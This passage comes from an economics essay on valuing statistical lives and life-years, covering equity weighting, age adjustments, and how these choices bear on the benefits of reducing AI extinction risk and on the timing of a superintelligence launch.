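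The weights apply to costs too, which does much to settle the dispute. Suppose the measure costs $100 per person protected. If the poorer person pays, the weighted cost is $2,000 and the weighted benefit is $1,420, so the measure fails, as Sunstein would want. If the richer person pays for the poorer one's protection, the weighted cost is only $100 and the measure passes, as Broome would want. A uniform American VSL with unweighted costs would approve the measure in both cases, which would be wrong when the poorer person pays.

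Farrow points out that agencies already use such weights without saying so. If the VSL varies with income and an agency holds it constant, the agency in effect scales each person's willingness to pay to the average. With an American income elasticity of about 0.5, the weight is 2.1 for the poorest fifth of households and 0.5 for the richest. But agencies weight only deaths, and still count a dollar of cost the same for everyone.

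Cordes objects that weighting blends efficiency and fairness into a single number. He also argues that the claim that a dollar matters less to a richer person rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence. He would show who gains and who pays, and leave the weighing to politicians. That is sensible advice on presentation, but it doesn't make the unweighted total neutral, because counting every dollar equally is also a judgement about whose dollars matter.

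Equity weighting can change global estimates substantially. Brian Prest and co-authors reported in *Science* in 2024 that it raises the social cost of carbon, because so much of the damage falls on people poorer than the average American. The size of the increase depends on whose income is the standard. In the example, the poorer person's protection is worth $1,420 when weighted to American incomes, and the richer person's is worth $71 when weighted to the poorer country's incomes. Either standard works if the analyst weights costs in the same way. Comparing a benefit in weighted dollars with a budget in ordinary dollars is a mistake unless the people paying have the standard income.

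### The dispute of 1995

Economists and governments argued over these questions three decades ago. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, completed its second report in 1995. A chapter on the social costs of climate change, led by the British economist David Pearce, valued a death at about $1.5 million in rich countries and at a tenth of that or less in the poorest. The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, publicized the ratio, and India's environment minister wrote to other governments to reject it.

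Government delegates must approve each report's summary line by line, and many rejected the figures. Pearce and his colleagues refused to change them. The delegates eventually approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or how to add them up across countries.

Pearce's side reasonably argued that the figures described what people would pay and implied nothing about what those people were worth. But the critics had the better argument in this case. Rich countries had produced most of the emissions, while most of the deaths were expected in poor countries. Nobody was proposing to charge poor people, so there was no worry about making them pay for safety they could not afford. In 1997 Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and Pearce, who had all worked on the chapter, showed that equity weights could turn their unequal values into a single value per death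 under the conditions in the example above.

### When one event threatens every country

A climate fund can choose to save more people in Canada or more in Haiti, so placing different values on lives in the two countries affects who lives. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction reduces that risk equally for everyone, without sacrificing some people to save others.

If everyone's risk falls by 1 in 10,000, adding up country-specific values gives the same total as applying their population-weighted average to all 8.3 billion people. At the OECD's $2.7 million, this is about $2.2 trillion. A uniform value raises the total only if it is higher than that average, as the American one is. An analyst who dislikes unequal values can therefore use the world average without changing the result, and the remaining argument is about how high the value should be.

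Using the American value for everyone gives $7.1 trillion, about three times what the world's people would pay out of their own incomes. That figure makes sense as a ceiling on spending only if people with American incomes cover the whole cost, so it would be a poor guide to how much a worldwide levy should raise.

Country-specific values are more useful for deciding how countries should split the cost. In the simplified world of 1 billion people with American incomes and 7 billion with a twentieth as much, a measure might cost $1 trillion and cut everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000. If countries contribute in proportion to what their people would pay, with an income elasticity of 1, each rich person pays about $741 and each poor person about $37, in each case roughly half of what the protection is worth to them. If countries instead value every life equally and share the cost on that basis, everyone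 pays $125. That is more than the $71 the protection is worth to each poor person and less than a tenth of the $1,420 it is worth to each rich person.

Whose lives count matters more here than whether the figure is uniform or varies by country. On the OECD's figures, the United States receives about 13 per cent of the world's benefit. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It would fail an American analysis that counted only Americans, but would pass comfortably if all the countries that gained from it shared the cost. The other countries would have to contribute about $354 billion, or about $44 for each person living outside the United States. Every country would gain whether or not it contributed, so some would be tempted not to contribute.

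All of this assumes that the catastrophe kills people at the same rate everywhere. By Shulman and Thornley's definition, a global catastrophe could leave more than 3 billion survivors, and if an AI-designed disease caused it, they might mostly live in countries with good hospitals. In the simplified world, a 1-in-10,000 cut in the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people is worth about $1.2 trillion if the deaths are spread evenly, but only $355 billion with country-specific values if all the victims are poor. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so the objection of 1995 applies again in full. For such a catastrophe, an analyst should show the total at the world average value next to the country-specific one.

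## Should deaths be valued per life or per year of life lost?

Every total so far has counted deaths, whatever the victims' ages. An analyst can instead count the years of life lost and put a price on each year. American agencies rarely do this in their main estimates, though some report it as a check. Both times an agency gave old or young people a different VSL, it later backed down.

### From a life to a year

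The earlier value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), $355,000, is $14.2 million divided by 40, roughly the number of years the average worker in a wage-risk study has left to live.

Most economists also discount, on the view that people care less about a year of life the further off it is. The formula, as Aldy and Viscusi give it in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (2008), is

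VSLY = r × VSL ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

where r is the discount rate and L is the number of years left. At 3 per cent over 40 years, this is $426,000 ÷ 0.693, or about $614,000. The result is higher than $355,000 because 40 discounted years count for only about 23, so each one has to carry more of the $14.2 million. At 7 per cent the VSLY is about $1.07 million. Two papers can therefore quote VSLYs that differ threefold while agreeing exactly about the VSL.

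An analyst who uses a discounted VSLY must discount the years lost at the same rate. It is an error, for example, to multiply $614,000 by a newborn's 78 undiscounted years, which gives nearly $48 million. The table shows the results of using each version correctly.

| Years of life left | Single VSL | $355,000 a year, undiscounted | $614,000 a year, discounted at 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $14.2 million | $26.6 million | $18.2 million |
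| 40 | $14.2 million | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| 20 | $14.2 million | $7.1 million | $9.1 million |
| 10 | $14.2 million | $3.6 million | $5.2 million |

Both versions assume that a year of life is worth the same to a person at 20 as at 80, so the VSL falls in proportion to the years left, discounted or not. Economic theory gives this assumption only limited support. In the simulations that Aldy and Viscusi review, the VSL falls steadily with age if people can borrow and insure themselves perfectly, but rises and then falls if they can't. A 20-year-old has many years to protect but little money, and can't borrow against the earnings of middle age. An older person has fewer years to protect but may have savings and less reason to keep them.

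Counting years makes most sense when a measure extends life only briefly. Suppose a new drug gives dying patients one more month each. An official who valued each month at a full VSL would approve the drug at a cost of $14 million a patient. At $614,000 per year of life, the month is worth about $51,000. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024) report in *A Tale of the Tails* that the Food and Drug Administration has used life-years in some of its analyses. They think the method suits such cases, but for most other purposes they want one VSL at every age.

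### What workers' pay shows about age

Aldy and Viscusi tested the assumption with American wages. Earlier studies had assigned every worker in an industry the same death rate, but in nearly every industry older workers are more likely to die on the job, even though they are less likely to get hurt. Aldy and Viscusi therefore calculated death rates by industry and age group from the federal census of fatal work injuries. They then ran 360 wage regressions, one for each age from 18 to 62 in each year from 1993 to 2000, and fitted a curve through the results.

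In 2000 dollars, the VSL rose from $4.9 million at age 18 to $8.3 million at 39, then fell to $1.7 million at 62. Part of that fall is due to differences between generations. A worker who was 60 in 1995 grew up in a poorer country than one who was 30, and could expect to earn less over a lifetime. When Aldy and Viscusi adjusted for year of birth, the VSL peaked later, at $7.8 million at age 46, and fell only to $5.1 million at 62.

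A constant VSLY requires the VSL to fall at every age, but the VSL doesn't fall before 40. The VSLY isn't constant after 40 either. Adjusted for year of birth, it peaks at $401,000 at age 54, and at 62 it is still higher than at any age up to 39. This evidence suggests that applying one VSLY to everybody undervalues the remaining years of people in their fifties and early sixties.

The curve of VSL by age is imprecise. For workers aged 45 to 54, the estimated VSL was $1.8 million in 1993 and $8.1 million in 2000, and attitudes to risk don't change that much in seven years. The general shape is more believable, because the VSL peaked between ages 25 and 44 in all eight years.

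In 2022 dollars, Kniesner and Viscusi put the value of a statistical life on the same curve at $6.1 million at age 18, $14.3 million at the peak and $9.4 million at age 62, with an average VSLY of $516,000. They also cite a survey by Hammitt and Tunçel, which asked people directly about gains in life expectancy and found an average value of $500,000 per year. The two methods give similar averages, but the value of a year was not constant in either.

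### Older people

The wage evidence stops at age 62, and surveys of older people give mixed results. Some studies of workers over 50 and their spouses find that the VSL stays level or rises with age. One survey of American adults of all ages found that it rises and then falls. Others found no statistically significant link with age, or a decline of varying size. It is therefore uncertain whether a typical 80-year-old would pay more or less than a typical 50-year-old for the same small reduction in risk.

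Officials in the Bush administration used a lower value for older people in an alternative estimate of the benefits of Clear Skies, a plan to cut pollution from power plants. They valued a death under the age of 70 at $3.7 million and a death above it at $2.3 million, which is 37 per cent less. The reduction came from a 1982 British survey, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*. Critics called it the "senior death discount", and older people and environmental groups protested at public hearings for more than a month. *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies* (Seelye and Tierney, 2003) reports that on 7 May the EPA's administrator, Christie Whitman, told reporters that the agency would "not, I repeat, not" use an age-adjusted analysis in its decisions.

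John Graham, the White House official who had championed the policy, also dropped the discount in a memorandum to agencies on 30 May. He still wanted agencies to report life-years alongside lives, arguing that counting years can distinguish a rule that gives older people five or ten more years from a rule that gives them one. According to a Federalist Society article that quotes the memorandum, his office also accepted that a single VSLY could badly understate the benefits of rules that mainly protect older people. White House officials had already pointed out that the Clear Skies analysis included a version with a higher value per remaining year for people over 65, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. That version was closer to what Aldy and Viscusi later found, but it got much less attention than the discount.

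The protesters' suspicion about motive was reasonable. Carol Browner, who ran the EPA under President Clinton, said that the life-expectancy method and other conservative assumptions had cut the estimated benefits of one air pollution rule from $77 billion to $8 billion. A 37 per cent discount for some of the victims can't produce a 90 per cent fall, so the other assumptions must have mattered a good deal, but all of them lowered the total.

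COVID-19 raised the issue again because it killed mostly old people. Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren (2020), in *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?*, used three methods to value the 88,243 American deaths recorded between February and May 2020, 81 per cent of them among people aged 65 or over. All three start from a VSL of $10.63 million at age 40. The first applies this figure to every death. The second divides it by discounted life expectancy to get a VSLY of $455,484. The third varies the VSL with age, following the shape of Aldy and Viscusi's curve.

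| Method | Value at under 1 | Value at 85 and over | Average per COVID-19 death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same VSL at every age | $10.63 million | $10.63 million | $10.63 million | $938 billion |
| Constant VSLY | $13.88 million | $2.03 million | $4.47 million | $395 billion |
| VSL that rises, then falls | $5.38 million | $8.15 million | $8.31 million | $773 billion |

Valuing life-years instead of lives cuts the total by 58 per cent, which can reverse a conclusion about policy. *The Benefits and Costs of Using Social Distancing to Flatten the Curve* (Thunström and colleagues, 2020) estimated that social distancing would save 1.24 million American lives and cost $7.2 trillion in lost output. The benefit is $13.2 trillion with the same VSL for everyone, $10.3 trillion with the third method, and $5.5 trillion, less than the cost, with a constant VSLY. The policy breaks even at an average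 of $5.85 million per death, which lies between the second and third averages in the table.

The $8.31 million average is a compromise that deserves little trust. Aldy and Viscusi had no wage data for people over 62, so Robinson and her co-authors gave everyone older the value at 62. Four-fifths of the deaths were among people over 62, so the average mostly reflects that assumption. When they used the version of the curve that ignores year of birth, the average fell to $4.18 million, slightly below the result from life-years. The two curves come from the same paper but give averages that differ by a factor of two, and almost all of the difference comes from deaths of people over 62, whom neither curve covers.

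The constant-VSLY calculation assumes that people who died of COVID-19 would otherwise have lived as long as others their age. Many were already ill, so they probably lost fewer years than that, and the life-year total of $395 billion would then be too high.

### Children

Children have no wages or money of their own, so economists ask what parents would pay to protect them. *Notice of availability of final guidance for estimating value per statistical life* (2024), published by the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission, lists five publications in which parents valued a cut in their child's risk at 1.2 to 2.9 times the same cut in an adult's. The middle of the range is about 2, which is also the ratio in the only survey that covered the whole United States. The agency therefore set the value of a statistical life at $13.0 million for adults and $26.0 million for anyone under 18, in 2023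 dollars.

The evidence for doubling is thin. The samples included parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida, and only two of the five publications passed the test that people should pay proportionally more for a larger cut in risk. The ratio of 1.2 was not statistically distinguishable from 1. Parents' actual behavior gives mixed evidence. Kniesner and Viscusi describe one study in which parents' spending of money and time on car seats implied a VSL of only $1.4 million for a small child. Another study gave $6.4 million to $11.5 million, within the range for adults' use of seat belts. Car purchases suggested that families value children and adults about equally. Bicycle helmets suggested a lower value for children, but that comparison is unreliable because adult helmets cost more.

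An adult's VSL measures what that person would pay for their own safety, while a child's measures what somebody else would pay, and better surveys would not remove this difference. The CPSC acknowledged the problem and called the parents' view the next best solution. But if parents' love for their children counts, it is hard to see why the love of grown children for their elderly parents, or of husbands and wives for each other, should not. If such love is counted only for children, part of any gap between their VSL and adults' comes from the method.

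The agency had considered and rejected life-years. It thought a constant VSLY required too many strong assumptions, and it doubted that it could forecast how many children of each age a faulty product would kill. It noted, however, that life-years would give a similar result. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a newborn has 39.7 discounted years left and a 48-year-old (the average age of American adults) has 24.2, so the newborn's death counts 1.6 times as much.

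The commissioners disagreed about the guidance. Trumka, in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*, welcomed it as a win for families that would save "countless kids". His fellow commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Joint Statement of Commissioners Peter A Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, called it economically questionable and legally risky. On 24 February 2026 the agency withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) and went back to one VSL for all ages. In its press release the CPSC described the old policy as "double-counting the lives of children".

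The agency's best argument for withdrawing the guidance was that it halved the value of a person's life at 18 and made no other adjustment for age, so a newborn counted the same as a 17-year-old. Lisa Robinson, whose research the agency had relied on, had made this objection in 2023 and suggested that agencies look at methods with a smoother decline. The agency also cited the small number of surveys, the lack of any similar policy elsewhere in government, and a worry that rules protecting older people would lose priority.

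Other parts of the notice are weaker. The commission complained that the guidance never defined a child, but in 2024 it had said it meant people under 18. It warned that courts might strike down rules that used the doubled value, citing a window-blind rule that a court had thrown out, but the passage it quoted from that ruling was about arithmetic mistakes. Its fear that a multiplier could look like a way to inflate benefits is fairer, and it mirrors what Browner had said about the senior discount.

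The OECD had similarly recommended in 2025 that governments not adjust the VSL for age, and specifically that they not give children a higher value, because the evidence was not robust enough to justify doing so systematically. That is sensible advice for an agency that needs a rule it can defend in public, but it is weaker as a claim about what people would pay. A single VSL for all ages is also an assumption, and there is no robust evidence that children and 85-year-olds have the same VSL as 40-year-old workers.

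### Life-years at $100,000 each

Shulman and Thornley also ran their calculation in life-years, as a check on the $646 billion they had obtained by counting American deaths. They estimated that preventing a global catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone would save 14.58 billion years of American life, or about 44 years per person. The steps are:

1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe saves 0.001 × 14.58 billion, or 14.58 million years, if everyone would die.
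2. If five people in nine would die, it saves 8.1 million years.
3. At $100,000 each, those years are worth $810 billion.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent for ten years, $810 billion comes to about $412 billion.

This is just above the $400 billion cost of their measures, which break even if a year of life is valued at about $97,000. At $50,000 a year, the benefit would be $206 billion, about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures would still be worthwhile at that value, since some are much more cost-effective than others.

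The $100,000 comes from a limit on what medical treatments should cost, not from the VSL. American health-care researchers have long cited $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) as the most a treatment should cost, and the figure became prominent in the mid-1990s. Shulman and Thornley argue that it has no particular moral or economic basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation or growth. Updating it gives more than $100,000. They make the same complaint about the £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY that they attribute to Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund.

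A health-care threshold and a VSLY measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to match. A health service with a fixed budget uses a threshold to judge whether a new drug does more good than the treatments it would displace, so the threshold depends on the size of the budget and how well the service spends it. A VSLY depends on what people would pay out of their own incomes for their own safety. The undiscounted VSLY of $355,000 is about three and a half times Shulman and Thornley's $100,000 threshold and seven times the old $50,000 threshold. The discounted VSLY of $614,000 is about six times the $100,000 threshold and twelve times the $50,000 one.

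The dollar value chosen for a life-year affects the result more than the choice between counting lives and counting years. Even the cautious VSL of $7 million, spread over 44 years, gives about $160,000 a year. Using $160,000 instead of $100,000 would bring the life-year total back to roughly $646 billion. At $355,000 a year, the same cut in risk is worth about $1.46 trillion. The $614,000 figure is discounted, so it would be wrong to apply it to the 14.58 billion undiscounted years.

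A QALY is a year in full health, but Shulman and Thornley multiply a price per QALY by ordinary years of life, many of which people spend in poor health, especially in old age. This overstates the benefit. Strictly, the 14.58 billion years should be reduced somewhat, and because the benefit exceeds the cost by only 3 per cent, even a small reduction would make the check fail. That matters less than it seems, because the $100,000 price per QALY was deliberately low.

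The right figure depends on where the money comes from. AI safety research is more likely to compete with road, air-quality and other safety programmes, for which agencies use the VSL, than with hospitals for a fixed health budget. Applying a health-care threshold would therefore hold it to a much stricter test than those programmes face. That threshold would be the fair comparison if the research did compete with hospitals.

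### Which way is fairer?

A single VSL has a simple moral appeal, because it counts everyone's death equally. Kniesner and Viscusi defend it on these grounds, because it gives everybody the same protection per unit of risk. Valuing life-years can disadvantage people who are likely to die early for other reasons, including many who are poor or ill. An analyst can avoid this by using one life expectancy for everybody of the same age. QALYs also reduce the value of a year lived with a disability, and the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, has objected to them for that reason.

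Supporters of life-years reply that people who die younger lose more. A five-year-old who dies loses about 74 years and an 85-year-old loses about six. If both deaths count for $14.2 million, a year of the older person's life counts about twelve times as much as a year of the child's. Supporters also argue that favouring the young is unlike favouring a race or a nationality, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. On this view, a policy that gives more protection early in life treats people equally over their whole lives, an idea that health economists call "fair innings".

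This argument is strong for a rule that has always been in place, but weaker for one that a government introduces today. People who are now 80 got no extra protection as children in the 1940s, so a new rule would disadvantage them now without having helped them earlier. But most of them have had the long life that the rule is meant to secure for everyone, so the objection weakens the argument without defeating it.

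Trumka made a different case, calling children "the most valuable asset to our future as a nation". Few parents think of their children this way, and the reasoning leads back to valuing people by their lost earnings, which would assign almost no value to the lives of retired people.

The approach that follows people's own choices most closely is also the only one that hardly anybody defends as fair. On Aldy and Viscusi's curve, in 2022 dollars, a 46-year-old's death counts for $14.3 million and an 18-year-old's for $6.1 million, largely because the 18-year-old can't yet afford safety. Extending the curve back to infancy would put the value of a small child's life close to zero. Broome's objection about poor countries also applies to the young.

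Robinson's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) attributes some of the public's hostility to age adjustments to people mistaking the VSL for the government's opinion of what a person is worth. A clearer name might have calmed some of the protesters of 2003, but they would still have had grounds to object, because a lower figure for people over 70 makes officials less likely to approve a rule that would save those people's lives.

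## What do age adjustments do when people of every age die at once?

Most hazards that agencies regulate fall on particular age groups. Soot and COVID-19 kill mainly old people, and badly designed cots kill infants. A change in how an agency treats age can therefore more than halve the estimated benefit of one rule and double that of another. An AI catastrophe that killed everybody would kill people of each age in proportion to their share of the population, so adjustments that raise the value of some lives and lower the value of others would largely cancel.

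### The whole population, counted in lives and in years

Shulman and Thornley's 14.58 billion American life-years, divided among about 340 million people, average about 43 years each, close to the 40 years the typical worker in a wage-risk study has left. If the VSLY is derived by dividing the $14.2 million VSL by those 40 years, it is $355,000, and the average American's 43 years are worth $15.2 million, only 7 per cent more than the VSL. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is then worth $483 billion to the United States using the VSL and $518 billion using the VSLY.

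Discounting has a small opposite effect, because it reduces a child's remaining years far more than an old person's. If people's remaining years were spread evenly from 0 to 86, the average would still be 43. But at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $614,000 per discounted year, the average death would count for about $13 million, 8 per cent below the single VSL.

Valuing life-years instead of lives changes the American total by less than 10% in either direction, and the choice between two agencies' base values can matter more.

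If the VSL rises and then falls with age, the adjustments don't cancel in this way. On Aldy and Viscusi's curve, both the young and the old count for less than people in their forties, and nobody counts for much more. With the values that Robinson and her co-authors used for COVID-19, a rough interpolation puts the average across all Americans about a fifth below a single VSL.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that people worldwide have 40 years left on average. He subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73 and rounds down. His inputs are right (the United Nations put life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years in 2024), but the subtraction gives too low an answer because people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood. GeoRank's online *Life Expectancy* calculator, based on the UN's life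 tables for 2026, gives a 30-year-old another 48 years.

A better average has to cover every age. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *Highlights from the 2024 World Population Data Sheet*, 25 per cent of the world's people are under 15 and 10 per cent are 65 or older. If the younger group has roughly 68 years left, the older group roughly 12, and everyone else about 41, the average is about 45 years, or some 374 billion life-years for 8.3 billion people.

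At the OECD's world VSL of $2.7 million, a year of life is worth $67,500 if the typical person in the underlying studies had 40 years left, so 45 years are worth about $3.0 million. Counting years instead of lives therefore raises the value of a 1-in-10,000 cut in the probability of extinction by about an eighth, from $2.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion. That increase is small compared with the margin of error around the $2.7 million.

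Counting years of life left also doesn't seem to favour rich countries. People have an estimated 45 years left on average worldwide, compared with 43 in the United States. The United States has a younger population than Japan, where 29 per cent of people are 65 or older. These figures seem to conflict with Bostrom's argument that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even after allowing for the younger populations of poor countries. But the gap is small and the estimate of 45 is rough, so this is only weak evidence.

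Doubling the value for children, as in the American consumer agency's withdrawn guidance, has a larger effect. A quarter of the world is under 15, so about 30 per cent must be under 18. Doubling their value would raise the average value per death by about 30 per cent, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. In the United States, where children are a little over a fifth of the population, the increase would be about 22 per cent. An analyst who doubled the value for children and also counted years of life lost would give children extra weight twice.

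### If the catastrophe is ten years away

A future catastrophe would kill a different population from the one alive today, and Jones allows for this in his spending model. He starts with a 40-year-old who has a VSL of $10 million and 40 years left to live. When the danger arrives ten years later, that person will have 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value by a quarter, to $7.5 million.

This amounts to a constant VSLY of $250,000. Wage data give it little support at these ages, since Aldy and Viscusi's VSL, adjusted for year of birth, peaks at 46 and should be about as high at 50 as at 40. The rule also gives odd results over longer periods. A danger 20 years away would have a value of $5 million per person, and one 40 years away would have none.

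Shulman and Thornley make almost the same adjustment when they count only the 80 per cent of life-years that would go to Americans already alive in 2025. They calculate that share for a catastrophe in 2035, using a projected population pyramid and life-expectancy tables. It is close to Jones's 75 per cent because people alive today have about 43 years left on average and will have lived nearly ten of them by 2035, which leaves a little over three-quarters.

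They get $517 billion by applying this share of life-years to a total based on lives, which is a slight mismatch. Children under ten in 2035 account for the other 20 per cent of life-years but only about 12 per cent of people, because each will have more than 70 years left. A share based on lives would give roughly $570 billion, so the mismatch makes their case look slightly weaker than it is.

Both adjustments leave out the people born between now and the catastrophe. NDTV's *65-Year-Olds Will Outnumber Those Under 18 by 2080*, a news report on UN figures, puts births to mothers under 18 at 4.7 million, or 3.5 per cent of the world total, which implies about 134 million births a year. In ten years there would be about 1.3 billion children under ten, nearly 15 per cent of a population of just under 9 billion. They would have over a fifth of the population's remaining years of life.

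These children differ from the future generations in longtermist arguments, who will never exist if humanity dies out. A child born in 2030 will exist whether or not a catastrophe follows in 2035, and the catastrophe would kill that child like anyone else. Cost-benefit analysis normally counts such people. An agency that values a dam's safety in 2040 counts everyone it expects to live below the dam then, including ten-year-olds who haven't been born yet.

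The reason to leave out the missing children is that they can't pay for protection now. Excluding them is right for showing that protection would be worth its cost to living Americans alone, but it understates the whole loss. Including them would raise Jones's value by about a third, from $7.5 million back to $10 million per person.

Jones's optional allowance for future generations is much bigger than that. It adds one future person for each living one and values each future person as a newborn, at twice the value of a 40-year-old. This triples the value at stake and raises the best spending share in his model from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. He includes no intermediate adjustment for the children who would be alive when the danger came.

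### If AI lengthens lives

All these calculations use today's life tables. AI might cure diseases or slow ageing, in which case an extinction would destroy more years of life than the tables show. If the average American had 86 years left instead of 43, the loss at $355,000 a year would double, to about $30 million per person. Discounting at 3 per cent removes most of the increase, because 43 years then count as 24, 86 years as about 31 (28 per cent more), and even 1,400 years as only 33.

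People would get those extra years only if the AI were built and worked as hoped. The same prospect that raises the loss from a catastrophe therefore also raises the cost of going without the technology, or of waiting for it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in a journal the following year, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's benefits. His planner maximizes expected welfare and has two options, to adopt AI permanently or never to adopt it. The highest acceptable risk is

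δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI if humanity survives)

In the main example, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption. The planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 per cent if relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, and up to 1.9 per cent if it is 3. Even infinite consumption raises these limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent, because extra consumption adds little to the wellbeing of people who already have plenty.

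Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk then rises to 29.0 per cent with γ at 2 and 26.5 per cent with γ at 3.

Jones's planner discounts future years at 1 per cent plus the death rate. With a death rate of 1 per cent, an endless run of years is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate to 0.5 per cent raises that to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. A 25 per cent chance of losing everything would bring 67 back to 50, so the planner would accept any smaller risk in exchange for the lower death rate, even with no other benefit.

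Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units". *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives the same point for one selfish person, whose discount rate is the sum of the ordinary risk of death and the risk of extinction, so that person has no reason to care whether they die from an ordinary cause or in an extinction. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

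The 29 per cent figure is also very sensitive to discounting. When Jones lowers the discount rate (before adding the death rate) from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent, future people get far more weight, and the acceptable risk with halved mortality exceeds 90 per cent. A figure that changes this much when the discount rate moves by less than 1.5 points can't be used to decide how much risk to accept.

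A more basic problem is that the planner cannot wait. Having AI now at a 20 per cent risk might be better than never having it, but much worse than having it ten years later at a 5 per cent risk. Jones himself says that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds pauses to Jones's simpler model, in which AI brings growth but no medical gains. A six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 or 0.95 per cent lowers welfare in most of the cases tried, because it delays growth. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent. When the planner can choose the length, pauses of 5 and 13 years are best in some cases. Houlden later found an error in the code for those results, and after the correction pausing is best in more of the cases. These figures don't establish the right delay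 for a life-extending AI, but they show that a highest acceptable risk is a poor guide when the risk is falling.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom makes the cost of waiting his main subject. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die of something. He considers only people who exist now. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if

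(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The limit depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If people gain only 20 years, Bostrom's limit is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. Discounting matters almost as much. At the 3 per cent rate he calls medium, his formulas put the limit at about 44 per cent even with the full 1,400 years. He also allows for people valuing each additional year of a very long life less, which makes them more cautious, just as few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

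Unlike Jones, Bostrom lets the launch wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his simplest model with timing, the best delay is

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. He finds that long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a middling pace. In later versions, he recommends moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, because researchers learn most from the finished system.

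Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. He sets m₀ at a constant 2.5 per cent a year to get 40 years of remaining life. But he also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The constant rate gets the total length of life about right but puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years.

The best delay under Bostrom's formula depends heavily on the assumed death rate. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months at a death rate of 2.5 per cent and about 11 years at 0.75 per cent. Today's population will die faster as it ages, which shortens the second delay to around ten years. His later models start from the same 2.5 per cent, so their short delays are probably biased downward too.

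An analyst who values delay has to choose how to adjust for age, because the people who die during a ten-year wait are mostly old. The choice hardly affects the value of preventing extinction. With a single VSL, and if AI would have saved everyone who died during the delay, a year's delay is as bad as a rise of 0.75 percentage points in the probability of extinction. The loss is much smaller if it is counted in years of life from today's life tables, because someone who dies at 80 has few years left. If AI could restore that person's youth, the loss would again be as great as anyone's.

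Bostrom argues that old and sick people gain from an early launch because they may not live to see a late one, while young people can wait for a safer system. Giving extra weight to people with few years left shortens the best delay. Assuming that life past about 70 adds little, a view he calls the "full cup", lengthens it. He rejects this view because illness and loneliness are part of why people value old age less, and a successful AI might remove them. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. These are good reasons to think that old people value their lives, but they don't show that a 20-year-old should bear a higher risk of extinction for an 80-year-old's sake.

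Critics have mostly attacked what Bostrom leaves out. On the online forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said the calculation assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, but expected people to quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a larger moral view and would not endorse that part as the whole. In the paper, he concedes that an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and that people may care about future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before 65. He is 58, so on Bostrom's account he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

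Leaving out other people's futures matters less in cost-benefit analysis than in ethics, because a VSL also measures mainly what people would pay for their own safety. But willingness to pay can include what people would give to keep their children alive and the world going. A calculation that counts only each person's own remaining years leaves that out, though it is likely to be a large part of what people would pay to prevent extinction.

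### Diseases that spare some ages

Everything so far assumes that the catastrophe kills people of all ages at the same rate, which is reasonable if no one survives. In an interview with Gilson, Jones named an AI-engineered "supervirus" in the wrong hands as one of two worst cases. If such a virus killed 5 billion people, it might kill people of some ages at higher rates than others.

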